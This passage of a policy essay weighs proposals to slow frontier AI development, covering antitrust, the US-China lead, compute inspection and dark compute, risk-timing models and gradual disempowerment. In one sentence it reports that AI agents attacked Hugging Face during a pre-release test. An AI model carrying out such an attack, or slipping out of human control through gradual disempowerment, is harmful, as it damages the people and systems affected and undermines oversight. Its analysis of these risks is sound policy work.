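The plaintiffs' case relies on a sequence of public statements. Amodei said a waiver would be necessary. Two days later, Altman said OpenAI did not intend to wait for an exemption or a law. The next day, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that cooperation with Anthropic and Google DeepMind had begun several weeks before. The plaintiffs treat Amodei's request as proof that the companies knew they were coordinating, and the decision to go ahead anyway as proof of intent. They have no internal documents or confidential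 witnesses, and they do not allege that the safety concerns are fake.

The companies' best defence is probably that their chief executives endorsed slowing down without agreeing on a speed. Lehane's statement is harder to defend, though companies can work together on safety without agreeing to hold back their products.

Even critics of the industry's size and lawyers who advise companies dispute how much AI companies need an antitrust waiver. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, argued that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the request for an exemption a ruse and proposed another structure for safety talks. Mills (2026), in *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic*, reported that Senators Banks and Schiff introduced a bill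 in July that would exempt AI companies when they share information about threats. That exemption would let companies warn one another about hackers, but it would not by itself let them agree on how fast to improve their models.

A law that limits each company would avoid most of this difficulty, because the companies would be following a government rule instead of an agreement with one another. It would also solve the prisoner's dilemma if the penalty for racing exceeded the gain from racing, which is 18 in the example. A company can also slow down alone without breaking antitrust law, as Anthropic did when it adopted its 14-day wait, but then its competitors can overtake it.

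### Who gains from a slower race?

Karpf's broader complaint was that every part of Amodei's plan benefits Anthropic. The company was ahead of OpenAI and preparing to go public, and it wanted the government to require testing it already did. Karpf believed that Amodei's concern was genuine but came second to his commercial ambitions. Amodei himself had promoted coordinated pacing as a way to give companies time "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Keeping that advantage makes it easier for a leading company to agree, but it would also keep its rivals behind.

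Mills reported a related criticism, that pacing would entrench the biggest companies against smaller rivals. That depends on the rule. If every company's models may improve by the same percentage each year, the order of the companies never changes. If the limit applies only above a certain capability level, smaller companies can catch up while the leaders wait. The cost of compliance also matters. Inspections that cost $20 million a year would be trivial for a company with $50 billion in revenue but ruinous for one with $30 million, so a law would need to exempt developers far from the frontier.

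In a June thread quoted by Willison (2026), the AI researcher Jeremy Howard proposed a test of whether an AI company sincerely wants to slow down recursive self-improvement. If it has the best model, it should promise not to use that model for frontier research, and everyone else should have access to it. He argued that the frontier would then, by definition, stop advancing, and no company could gain too much power over the others. He accused Anthropic of doing the opposite. Howard himself does not want to slow down recursive self-improvement, and would rather open it up to as many people as possible.

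Howard's rule would not completely stop the frontier from advancing. The second-best company could use the leader's model to overtake the leader, and would then have to stop using its own new model for research. The old leader could carry on with earlier models. But no company could use its lead to extend it, which would remove one of the strongest reasons to race. The rule would also give companies a reason to hide their best model or make it look weak, and wider access would make a dangerous model available to more people. Anthropic's 14-day wait is a small step towards Howard's idea, but it ends whether or not anyone outside the company has had access to the model.

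Amodei answers such critics with what he calls a race to the top. When a company shows that a careful practice is possible, competition for talent and customers pushes others to copy it. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices persuaded them, and says those companies nearly always become more interested in the practice. He acknowledges that this works best when Anthropic is ahead, and that being ahead speeds up the whole field. He also says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission.

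Recruitment may well spread easy practices, such as publishing a safety report, but it is less likely to persuade a competitor to fall months behind. Anthropic's steps are a weak test of its willingness to sacrifice, because Lifland estimates that the six-week delay to its next pretraining run would put off dangerous capabilities by only a few days. But a proposal can be good for both Anthropic and the public. A better test than Amodei's motives is whether the rule would restrain Anthropic at least as much as its competitors, and whether outsiders could enforce it against the company.

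### How much of its lead can the United States spend?

A law would bind every American company but no Chinese one. Lifland and colleagues estimated the American lead at about 4 to 8 months. They thought China would take about a year to catch up if American companies stopped completely, because its developers learn so much from American work. Chinese developers use algorithms discovered in the United States and train their models on the output of American ones, a practice known as distillation.

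These estimates allow a rough calculation for a speed limit. Suppose the lead is six months and China would need twelve to cover that distance if American progress stopped. China can then advance at half its present speed without new American models to learn from. Suppose too that the other half of its speed rises and falls with American progress. If 1 is full speed, then:

months until China catches up = 12 / (1 − American speed)

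| American speed | China catches up after | American progress by then | Total delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (halt) | 12 months | None | 12 months |
| 0.5 | 24 months | 12 months' worth | 12 months |
| 0.75 | 48 months | 36 months' worth | 12 months |

The total delay is the same in every row. A gentler limit makes the lead last longer but adds less delay each month, so it can't gain more time than a halt. It does spread the extra year over a period when people can study successively stronger models. Lifland and colleagues also concluded that the United States could gain at most about a year by slowing down alone. That is the low end of the year or two Amodei wants, and it would use up the whole lead.

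They gave several reasons to think a speed limit worthwhile. China also wants AI to be safe, so it might introduce its own limits. If it didn't, American companies could speed up again before China overtook them. The American lead may also be less secure than it looks, because American companies can't yet protect their models from a determined foreign government, and a country gains almost nothing by racing to build superhuman AI if a rival then steals it.

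Better security might therefore be worth losing some of the lead. Suppose American companies are six months ahead, but there is a 60% chance that Chinese spies steal the best model, which would reduce the lead to zero. The average lead is 2.4 months. If slowing down cut the lead to three months but gave companies time to reduce the chance of theft to 10%, the average would be 2.7 months. The benefit comes entirely from the better security, so a slowdown without it would only shorten the lead. Companies could also improve security without slowing down, though they would have to do it faster.

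Trump has rejected the idea. TechRadar's *Pacing The Frontier* quotes him as saying that the United States leads China, that he wants to keep it that way, and that "whoever wins AI, wins". Amodei also wants to protect the lead. *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* (Betz, 2026) reports that he would support a pause only as a verifiable global freeze that included China. He is willing to accept speed limits at home, which shows how much less a country gives up under a limit than under a pause.

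### What Beijing thinks of pacing

In his September essay, Amodei called for both cooperation with China and stricter limits on Chinese AI. He asked Washington not to sell China powerful chips or the equipment to make them, and to crack down on smuggling and on Chinese use of data centres abroad (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). Two days later, the Chinese foreign ministry condemned "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" (Castillo and Chan, 2026, *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development*). The state-backed newspaper Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook" and said its true purpose was to hold China back (The Straits Times, 2026, *China's Global Times blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI*).

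China's leaders are open to some kinds of AI safety policy. Castillo and Chan reported that the head of the Ministry of State Security had called for faster work on a system to manage AI security risks, and that Xi Jinping wants a global framework for governing AI. But even a limit that treats both countries alike would favour the one that is ahead. If capability doubles every year, a country six months behind is at about 71% of the leader's level. If both countries slow to a doubling every 18 months, the follower is still at about 71% but is now nine months behind.

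An agreement that keeps China behind could fail as the 1922 naval treaty did. Japan gave notice that it would leave that treaty after Britain and the United States refused it an equal fleet. China might likewise demand chips, or permission to catch up, in return for accepting a speed limit. Export controls preserve the lead that would let American companies slow down, but they also make an agreement look to China like a plan to keep it second.

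After Trump and Xi met in September, the White House announced a regular U.S.-China dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough to report, or what each side would tell the other. The White House said both sides had agreed to call AI "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, but the Chinese statement, quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), still called it AI.

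Presidents Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither government has explained how this would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). None of these announcements limits how fast either country may develop AI. The incident channel could still help, because countries that learn of each other's accidents may come to agree on what is dangerous.

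John Strand, who owns a security company, told TechRadar that slowing down works only if each side believes the other will too. He compared the situation to the nuclear arms race, in which rivals began to discuss limits once the consequences were serious enough. AI limits would be harder to verify, though, because satellites can photograph missile silos but can't see what the chips in a data centre are computing.

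### What would inspectors have to check?

The fullest draft of a US-China deal is the AI Futures Project's *Plan A*. Lifland and colleagues thought an international agreement might gain years or even decades, but would need stronger checks than an American law would. Embedded auditors should be enough for American companies, which are unlikely to tamper with the hardware in their own data centres, but a government could tamper with chips before they are installed, or with the machines that monitor them.

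They proposed three precautions:

1. Network taps would monitor the data that passes between chips.
2. Inspectors would convert data centres so that they can run finished models but not train new ones.
3. Both countries would act early to limit "dark compute", meaning chips that nobody monitors.

The first two are plausible because training a large model usually requires thousands of chips to exchange data constantly, while a finished model can run on a small group. If inspectors restricted the connections between groups, the data centre could serve customers but would struggle to train a frontier model. Reinforcement learning is harder to rule out because much of it consists of a model attempting tasks, which looks like ordinary use. Inspectors would also have to check this without reading customers' private conversations.

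Dark compute, meaning chips hidden from inspectors, matters more when the limit is strict. Suppose an agreement let countries use 5% of their monitored chips for capability research, and 1.5% of all chips were hidden. The hidden chips would add about 30% to the permitted research. If the agreement allowed 50%, they would add only about 3%. A mild speed limit can therefore hold with more hidden chips than a near-halt can, although inspectors would still have trouble telling mild cheating from permitted progress.

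Much of this equipment does not exist in a form that two rival governments would trust. Lifland and colleagues warned that if leaders wanted a deal before the equipment was ready, each country might have to switch off the large majority of its AI chips for a while. The two countries would also have to agree on the auditors, whom the American government could otherwise choose by itself.

### Building the ability to slow down first

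The Institute for Progress, which promotes faster technological progress, took a position between advocates and opponents of pacing. In *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026) found good evidence that AI was taking over more AI research, but much less evidence about how much this would speed up progress or how dangerous it would be. They warned that slowing down could delay economic growth and cures for diseases. They also feared that a government without a plan would respond to a crisis with a crude measure such as a broad ban on new data centres.

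They therefore wanted pacing to work as an "if-then" rule. The government would specify which kinds of automated research are likely to pose severe risks, and set thresholds. It would act only if a company crossed one, by giving that company incentives to move chips and staff to safety research or to new uses for existing AI. Frontier AI might still advance much faster than it does today, because the aim would be to prevent daily leaps as large as Claude Mythos's gain in hacking skill.

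Most of the 23 recommendations would be useful even if the danger turned out to be small. They include at least $84 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that tests AI models, and legal protection for whistleblowers. A consortium of government and industry would develop ways to verify how data centres are used, offer prizes for new methods, and build one data centre that outsiders could check completely. Intelligence agencies would work on ways to monitor foreign chips without permission. American officials would use the new dialogue with China to prepare joint guidelines and verification.

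The report also recommended tighter chip controls and better protection against theft and distillation, so, like Amodei's approach, it has the difficulty of asking China to cooperate while restricting it. But its plan makes the prisoner's dilemma easier to escape, because two countries that can check on each other have less to fear from slowing down first. Someone who thinks AI poses little danger can also support most of the plan, since it leaves the decision to slow down for later.

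Relying on thresholds is also a weakness. Fist and colleagues left them to later analysis, and companies will have strong reasons to dispute them once billions of dollars are at stake. If AI research accelerates as quickly as some models predict, the government may have only weeks to decide whether a company has crossed one. Lifland and colleagues agreed on the need to prepare, but thought the United States could already order a slowdown with almost no preparation. They wanted to try moderate limits immediately so that auditors could learn the work before anything depended on it.

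## Does slower growth make the outcome safer, or only later?

If every company and country kept to a speed limit, AI would reach each level of capability later. The extra time would reduce some risks and increase others, so whether people would be safer depends on the kind of danger.

### Two kinds of risk

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished between state risks and step risks. A state risk builds up for as long as the world stays in a dangerous condition. For example, every year in which countries keep nuclear missiles ready to launch brings another chance of nuclear war. A step risk, also called a transition risk, comes with a change, such as the arrival of superintelligent AI, and people face it once, no matter how long they took to get there. The forum post *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* attributes the name "transition risk" to the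 philosopher Toby Ord.

A speed limit adds to the state risk, because people live longer with AI that can already help hackers or weapon makers. It may reduce the transition risk by giving people longer to prepare. Suppose the approach to superintelligence takes five years at full speed and ten at half speed, and that each of those years carries a 0.5% risk of catastrophe. Suppose also that the transition itself carries a 20% risk at full speed and 15% at half speed. The total risk is then:

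full speed: 1 − 0.995^5 × 0.80 = 22.0%

half speed: 1 − 0.995^10 × 0.85 = 19.2%

The state risk nearly doubles, from 2.5% to 4.9%, but the total risk falls. If the extra preparation left the transition risk at 20%, the total would rise to 23.9%. In this example, the total is the same with or without slowing down if slowing down cuts the transition risk to 18%.

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) cites a 2021 model in which people should keep waiting as long as the yearly proportional increase in the chance of a safe transition exceeds the yearly state risk. If that chance is 80% and the state risk is 0.5% a year, another year of preparation has to raise the chance by more than 0.4 percentage points to justify the delay.

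### Can faster growth lower the total risk?

*Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) argues that people who want civilisation to survive should usually want technology to advance faster. The paper is about existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or an equally complete and permanent loss of welfare.

In the simplest model, the yearly risk of catastrophe depends only on how advanced technology is. If that risk never falls towards zero, a catastrophe will eventually happen at any speed of growth. If it does fall, faster growth shortens the time spent at dangerous levels of technology. Suppose a dangerous stretch of progress lasts 100 years and carries a risk of 0.1% a year, or 9.5% in total. Doubling the speed would cut the total to 4.9%, while halving the speed would raise it to 18.1%.

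Stopping growth is the worst choice in this model, because the risk then continues forever. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a disaster that returns the world to its condition in 1924. The yearly risk might be lower than today's, but people would live through the nuclear standoffs of the past century again.

This model doesn't explain why advanced technology should ever become safe. A second model does, by letting society give up some consumption for safety. As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose, so they spend a larger share of their wealth on safety. The yearly risk first rises and then falls. The result depends on three assumptions:

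1. Extra consumption loses its value quickly enough as people get richer.
2. Safety spending can outpace the danger, so a society that put all its new wealth into safety would reduce the yearly risk.
3. Governments strike the best balance between safety and consumption, though they needn't care much about the distant future.

In a simulation with a risk of 0.1% a year today, the yearly risk peaks about 25 years from now, and civilisation has about a 65% chance of surviving indefinitely. A sudden ten-year leap in technology would raise that chance by about 0.7 percentage points.

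Transition risk is less favourable to speed. Suppose the risk per year rises with the speed of progress raised to some power z. Faster progress also means less time at each level, so for any given stretch of progress:

accumulated risk = constant × speed^(z − 1)

If z is 0, the risk at any moment depends only on the state of technology, so halving the speed doubles the total risk. If z is 1, speed makes no difference, because each new technology is equally dangerous whenever it arrives. If z is 2, halving the speed halves the total risk. Supporters of pacing in effect claim that z is above 1 for AI, because they think rapid progress produces faults faster than people can correct them.

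Trammell and Aschenbrenner left this question open. They found that a good policy response could make faster growth safer even when z is somewhat above 1. One reason is that a single safety measure, such as testing sewage for new viruses, can cover several risky projects.

Their conclusion applies to speeding up all technology evenly, whereas a speed limit would slow only AI. They acknowledged that supporting vaccines while discouraging tools for engineering viruses may reduce risk more than changing the speed of all research. They also showed that if safety measures improve on a fixed schedule, regardless of technological progress, faster growth can make an avoidable catastrophe certain. Legislatures and inspectors work at a nearly fixed pace, so this exception may describe AI better than the main result does.

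In the discussion of *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to x risk and growth*, a forum user objected that standing still might be better if risk is low now but would peak very high with further growth. If reaching safety means going through a period with a total risk of 30%, standing still at a risk of 0.1% a year would take about 357 years to accumulate the same total risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accepted in a 2025 presentation that concern for the short term can justify slowing technology, but their argument is for people who care about survival over a much longer period.

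The first of their three assumptions can also count against taking risks with AI. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) describes a scenario in which the risk of extinction mounts as AI makes the economy grow. If the value of extra consumption falls quickly as people get richer, a planner should almost never choose that economy, however fast it grows. People who gain little from more wealth have little reason to risk extinction for it, and they also have a strong reason to pay for safety.

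In a December 2025 version of their work, Trammell and Aschenbrenner concluded that the risk-minimising growth rate is typically above zero and "may easily be high". So the safest speed may lie between a halt and full speed, but finding it for AI with their models requires an estimate of z.

### How many lives does a delay cost?

Bostrom compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. About 170,000 people die every day, and he expects a superintelligence with the right goals to cure diseases and reverse ageing. In his 2026 paper, he considers what timing would be best for people alive now, leaving out future generations.

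He begins with a choice between launching superintelligence immediately and never launching it. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. If everyone had the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, they would live about 1,400 years. Launching therefore increases life expectancy if:

(1 − risk of extinction) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any risk below 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the threshold would fall to 33%, so the result depends heavily on whether AI can reverse ageing.

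A speed limit affects when superintelligence arrives, and most of Bostrom's paper is about choosing that time. In his models the best delay is usually a few years at most, unless the initial risk is very high and safety research is slow. The best delay gets shorter if safety research is very fast, because people soon have what they need, or very slow, because waiting achieves little. It is longer for people who dislike gambling with their lives. Giving priority to the sick and the poor shortens it, because they have less to lose and may not live to see a later launch.

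Bostrom's models give everyone the same 1-in-40 chance of dying each year, which makes the average remaining lifespan 40 years. The actual death rate is lower because most people are still far from old age. About 0.75% of the world's population dies each year, which is 62 million people, or 170,000 a day. For a delay of a year or two, the models therefore overstate the deaths by a factor of about three. If the chance of a safe outcome is 80%, a year's delay has to raise it by 2 percentage points to offset the deaths during that year at Bostrom's rate, but by only 0.6 points at the actual rate.

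The same calculation applies to Amodei's proposed 60-day waiting period, which Gould and Bostock estimated would delay superintelligence by 126 days. About 21 million people would die in that time. The delay would still save more lives than that if it raised the chance of a safe outcome by more than about 0.2 percentage points. Nobody can estimate the risk that precisely, but a short delay clearly needs to reduce it only slightly to be worthwhile.

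Counting future generations would strengthen the case for waiting. Bostrom showed in 2003 that even very long delays can be worthwhile from that point of view if they make extinction less likely.

He also listed harms that a pause could do besides delay. An exemption for national security could move AI work into the military, where the public would see less of it. Enforcement could require a powerful system of control that pushes society toward totalitarianism, and a temporary pause could become a permanent ban. A speed limit is less likely to become a ban, because development continues under it, but it would need much of the same enforcement.

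### Is slow still too fast?

In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström called Bostrom's paper an argument for accelerationism, which he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. He also considers Amodei's version of pacing far too weak. After reading Amodei's November essay, Häggström wrote that the driver in his fog comparison would slow only to 85 kilometres an hour, not 50.

His reason was Anthropic's 14-day waiting period for new models. He supposed that six more generations of models would take AI from the start of recursive self-improvement to the point where Anthropic could no longer stop it, so the waits would add 84 days. That estimate is high because he assumed that no research happens during the waits, and Gould and Bostock put the delay at 37 days. Häggström thinks that a company on course to destroy the world should take every chance to delay or avoid doing so, whatever its competitors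 do.

The objection is that danger depends on the level AI reaches. If nobody knows how to control a superintelligence, building one in 2029 instead of 2028 delays the disaster without making it less likely. In the formula above, z would be 1.

The AI Futures Project expects extra time to help but thinks a mild slowdown would provide too little. If it takes ten years to learn how to align a superintelligence and two years at full speed to build one, developing at half speed would give researchers four years, six fewer than they need. Developers would have to slow to a fifth of full speed to give them all ten.

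The value of those four years depends on whether partial progress in safety research reduces risk. A slowdown too short to finish the research still helps if each year of work removes part of the risk, but most of the benefit is lost if a safety method protects nobody until it is complete.

Amodei's view fits the more hopeful case. He believes the size of the risk depends largely on how people build and govern AI, and the right choices can make it "very small". Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complained that Amodei asserted this without arguing for it. He agreed that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, apart from the economic and social effects, but doubted that careful work and moderate caution would be enough for superintelligence. A slower pace gives people time to be careful, which helps if carelessness is the main danger, but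 if the main danger is that the necessary science doesn't exist, the delay has to last as long as the science takes.

For this reason, the AI Futures Project would stop AI research first and then negotiate with China. Lifland wrote that American companies should resume only if the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, and should then go as slowly as they could without losing. He wants to cap AI's capability below the level at which it could threaten humanity's existence until people know with high confidence how to build systems above that level safely.

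#### Is time worth more near the end?

A complete shutdown could also prevent the research it is meant to make time for. Carlsmith criticises plans that only forbid development because they don't address the difficult task of letting safety research continue. He wants AI systems to do much of that research, since human researchers are too few and too slow. But he also supports building the means to slow down or stop. He argues that anyone who admits survival might require restraint, but refuses to prepare for it, has a plan to die in that case.

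In his more detailed models, Bostrom assumes that time is more useful once researchers have powerful systems to study. Safety research advances very rapidly for weeks or months after the first AGI system exists, and quickly for about another year. It then returns to roughly its earlier pace for several years before becoming very slow.

Under these assumptions, the best policy in many scenarios is to reach AGI quickly and then pause for a few months or years before deploying it, which Bostrom calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Sometimes even speeding up progress toward AGI is worthwhile. In a version of the analysis with safety tests, developers do better still by launching sooner if the system passes and waiting longer if it fails, which neither a fixed delay nor a speed limit alone allows.

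Bostrom chose these rates of progress to illustrate the idea, and nobody has measured them. His models also treat the launch of AGI as a single event, which he acknowledges is a simplification. The agents that attacked Hugging Face did so during a test, before OpenAI had released them. If an AGI system can do great damage before its developer deploys it, the pause comes too late.

A constant speed limit suits neither Bostrom nor his critics. It provides no additional time at the point where he thinks time is most valuable, and it never brings growth to the halt his critics want. A limit that tightened as AI approached AGI would suit Bostrom better, and if it reached zero early enough, it would also satisfy his critics.

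Slow progress could make such a stop easier to agree on. Ord thinks the United States and China could eventually agree not to build superintelligence, according to *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, a summary of his views. People currently have to extrapolate to see why advanced AI could be dangerous, but with gradual progress they would come to see the danger in systems that already exist.

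### Harm in acceptable steps

Some harms may be harder to notice when they arrive slowly. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit and colleagues argued that people could lose control of their future without any AI seizing power. Governments and companies serve human interests partly because they need people as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and customers. As AI takes over these roles, governments and companies have less reason to serve those interests. A government that gets most of its revenue from AI, for example, depends less on the consent of its citizens. Losses in one area also make it harder to resist losses in another, since people with less economic power usually have less political influence.

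Suppose organisations hand 5% of the remaining human decisions to AI every quarter. No single quarter would cause much alarm, yet people would make fewer than half of the original decisions after three and a half years, and about a tenth after eleven years. At half the speed, each quarter's change would be even easier to accept, and people would reach the same points after seven and twenty-two years. However, people who lose influence slowly have longer to notice and more time to use the influence they have left.

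A speed limit on capability might not slow gradual disempowerment at all, because organisations can keep handing decisions to models they already have. A cap on capability has the same problem. To prevent gradual disempowerment, governments would need fixed limits on how people use AI, such as a list of decisions that humans must make. The agreement between Trump and Xi on military decisions is an early example of such a limit.

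Safety standards can also slip one step at a time. Before the space shuttle *Challenger* broke up in 1986, NASA had found damage to the rubber seals in its booster rockets after several flights. Each shuttle had returned safely, so engineers and managers came to regard the damage as acceptable. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance.

Regulators who compare each AI model only with the one before it could make the same mistake. If they allow each new model to be up to 10% riskier than the last, the twentieth new model could be more than six times as risky as the original. A rule that no model may be more than three times as risky as the original would stop the twelfth new model. A level limit can therefore catch a gradual increase in risk that a rate limit misses, as long as the level limit measures the right thing.

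People can loosen a fixed limit too. OpenAI held back GPT-2 in 2019, but in 2026 it sold businesses access to GPT-6 Astra despite rating it critically dangerous in cybersecurity. Some of that change reflects what the company learned from earlier releases. The reason for loosening a standard matters. The US National Institutes of Health relaxed its rules on genetic engineering after scientists had tested the dangers, whereas NASA accepted damaged seals on the space shuttle because nothing had gone wrong yet. Regulators would be less likely to raise a fixed limit on AI without good reason if they had to publish new evidence first.

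### Acting on institutions instead

The case for slowing AI to protect society is weaker if capability doesn't determine how quickly AI changes society. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argue in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that people and organisations set that pace more than capability does. They call AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly. But they think AI executives who predict a century's progress in a few years often ignore the organisations and rules between AI's capabilities and their effects on society. They see the same error in critics who rely mainly on slowing capability growth to keep society safe.

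Narayanan and Kapoor set out this view in 2025 in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. *AI as Normal Technology* describes even electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies. The main example in the 2026 essay is medicine, where AI may speed up drug discovery but clinical trials take years. Kapoor and colleagues next want to ask how to make the trials faster, for instance by testing more drugs in computer simulations.

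This affects how much harm delaying AI would do. If doctors already have more promising drugs than they can test, finding new ones a few months later may cause no extra deaths, while faster trials would save lives. If every drug goes straight into an eight-year trial, a delay in discovery delays the cure by the same amount. Bostrom also expects that AI below the level of AGI would not reduce death rates quickly, because new treatments would still have to go through trials, so nearly all the lives saved in his calculation depend on superintelligence.

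Kapoor and colleagues would put more effort into reforming institutions and into resilience, which is society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it. They consider it the most neglected defence against AI's risks. The backlog of unpatched software flaws found by Claude Mythos Preview is a good example of why it is needed. Hiring more people to patch software would get such flaws fixed sooner without slowing AI.

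This argument works better for AI's benefits than for some of its harms. A hospital has to change how it works before AI can help its patients, but an AI agent can break into the hospital's computers without its cooperation. Better institutions could limit the damage, but they can't set the pace of an attack. Such dangers are still a reason to limit capability directly, especially while defenders are slow.

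Kapoor and colleagues accept that slowing change can gain valuable time. They object when people treat preserving the status quo as a goal in itself. They think opponents of self-driving cars do this, even though the cars are safer than human drivers. On this view, a government that limits the speed of AI progress should use the time to speed up its own work, such as drug approvals and software repairs.
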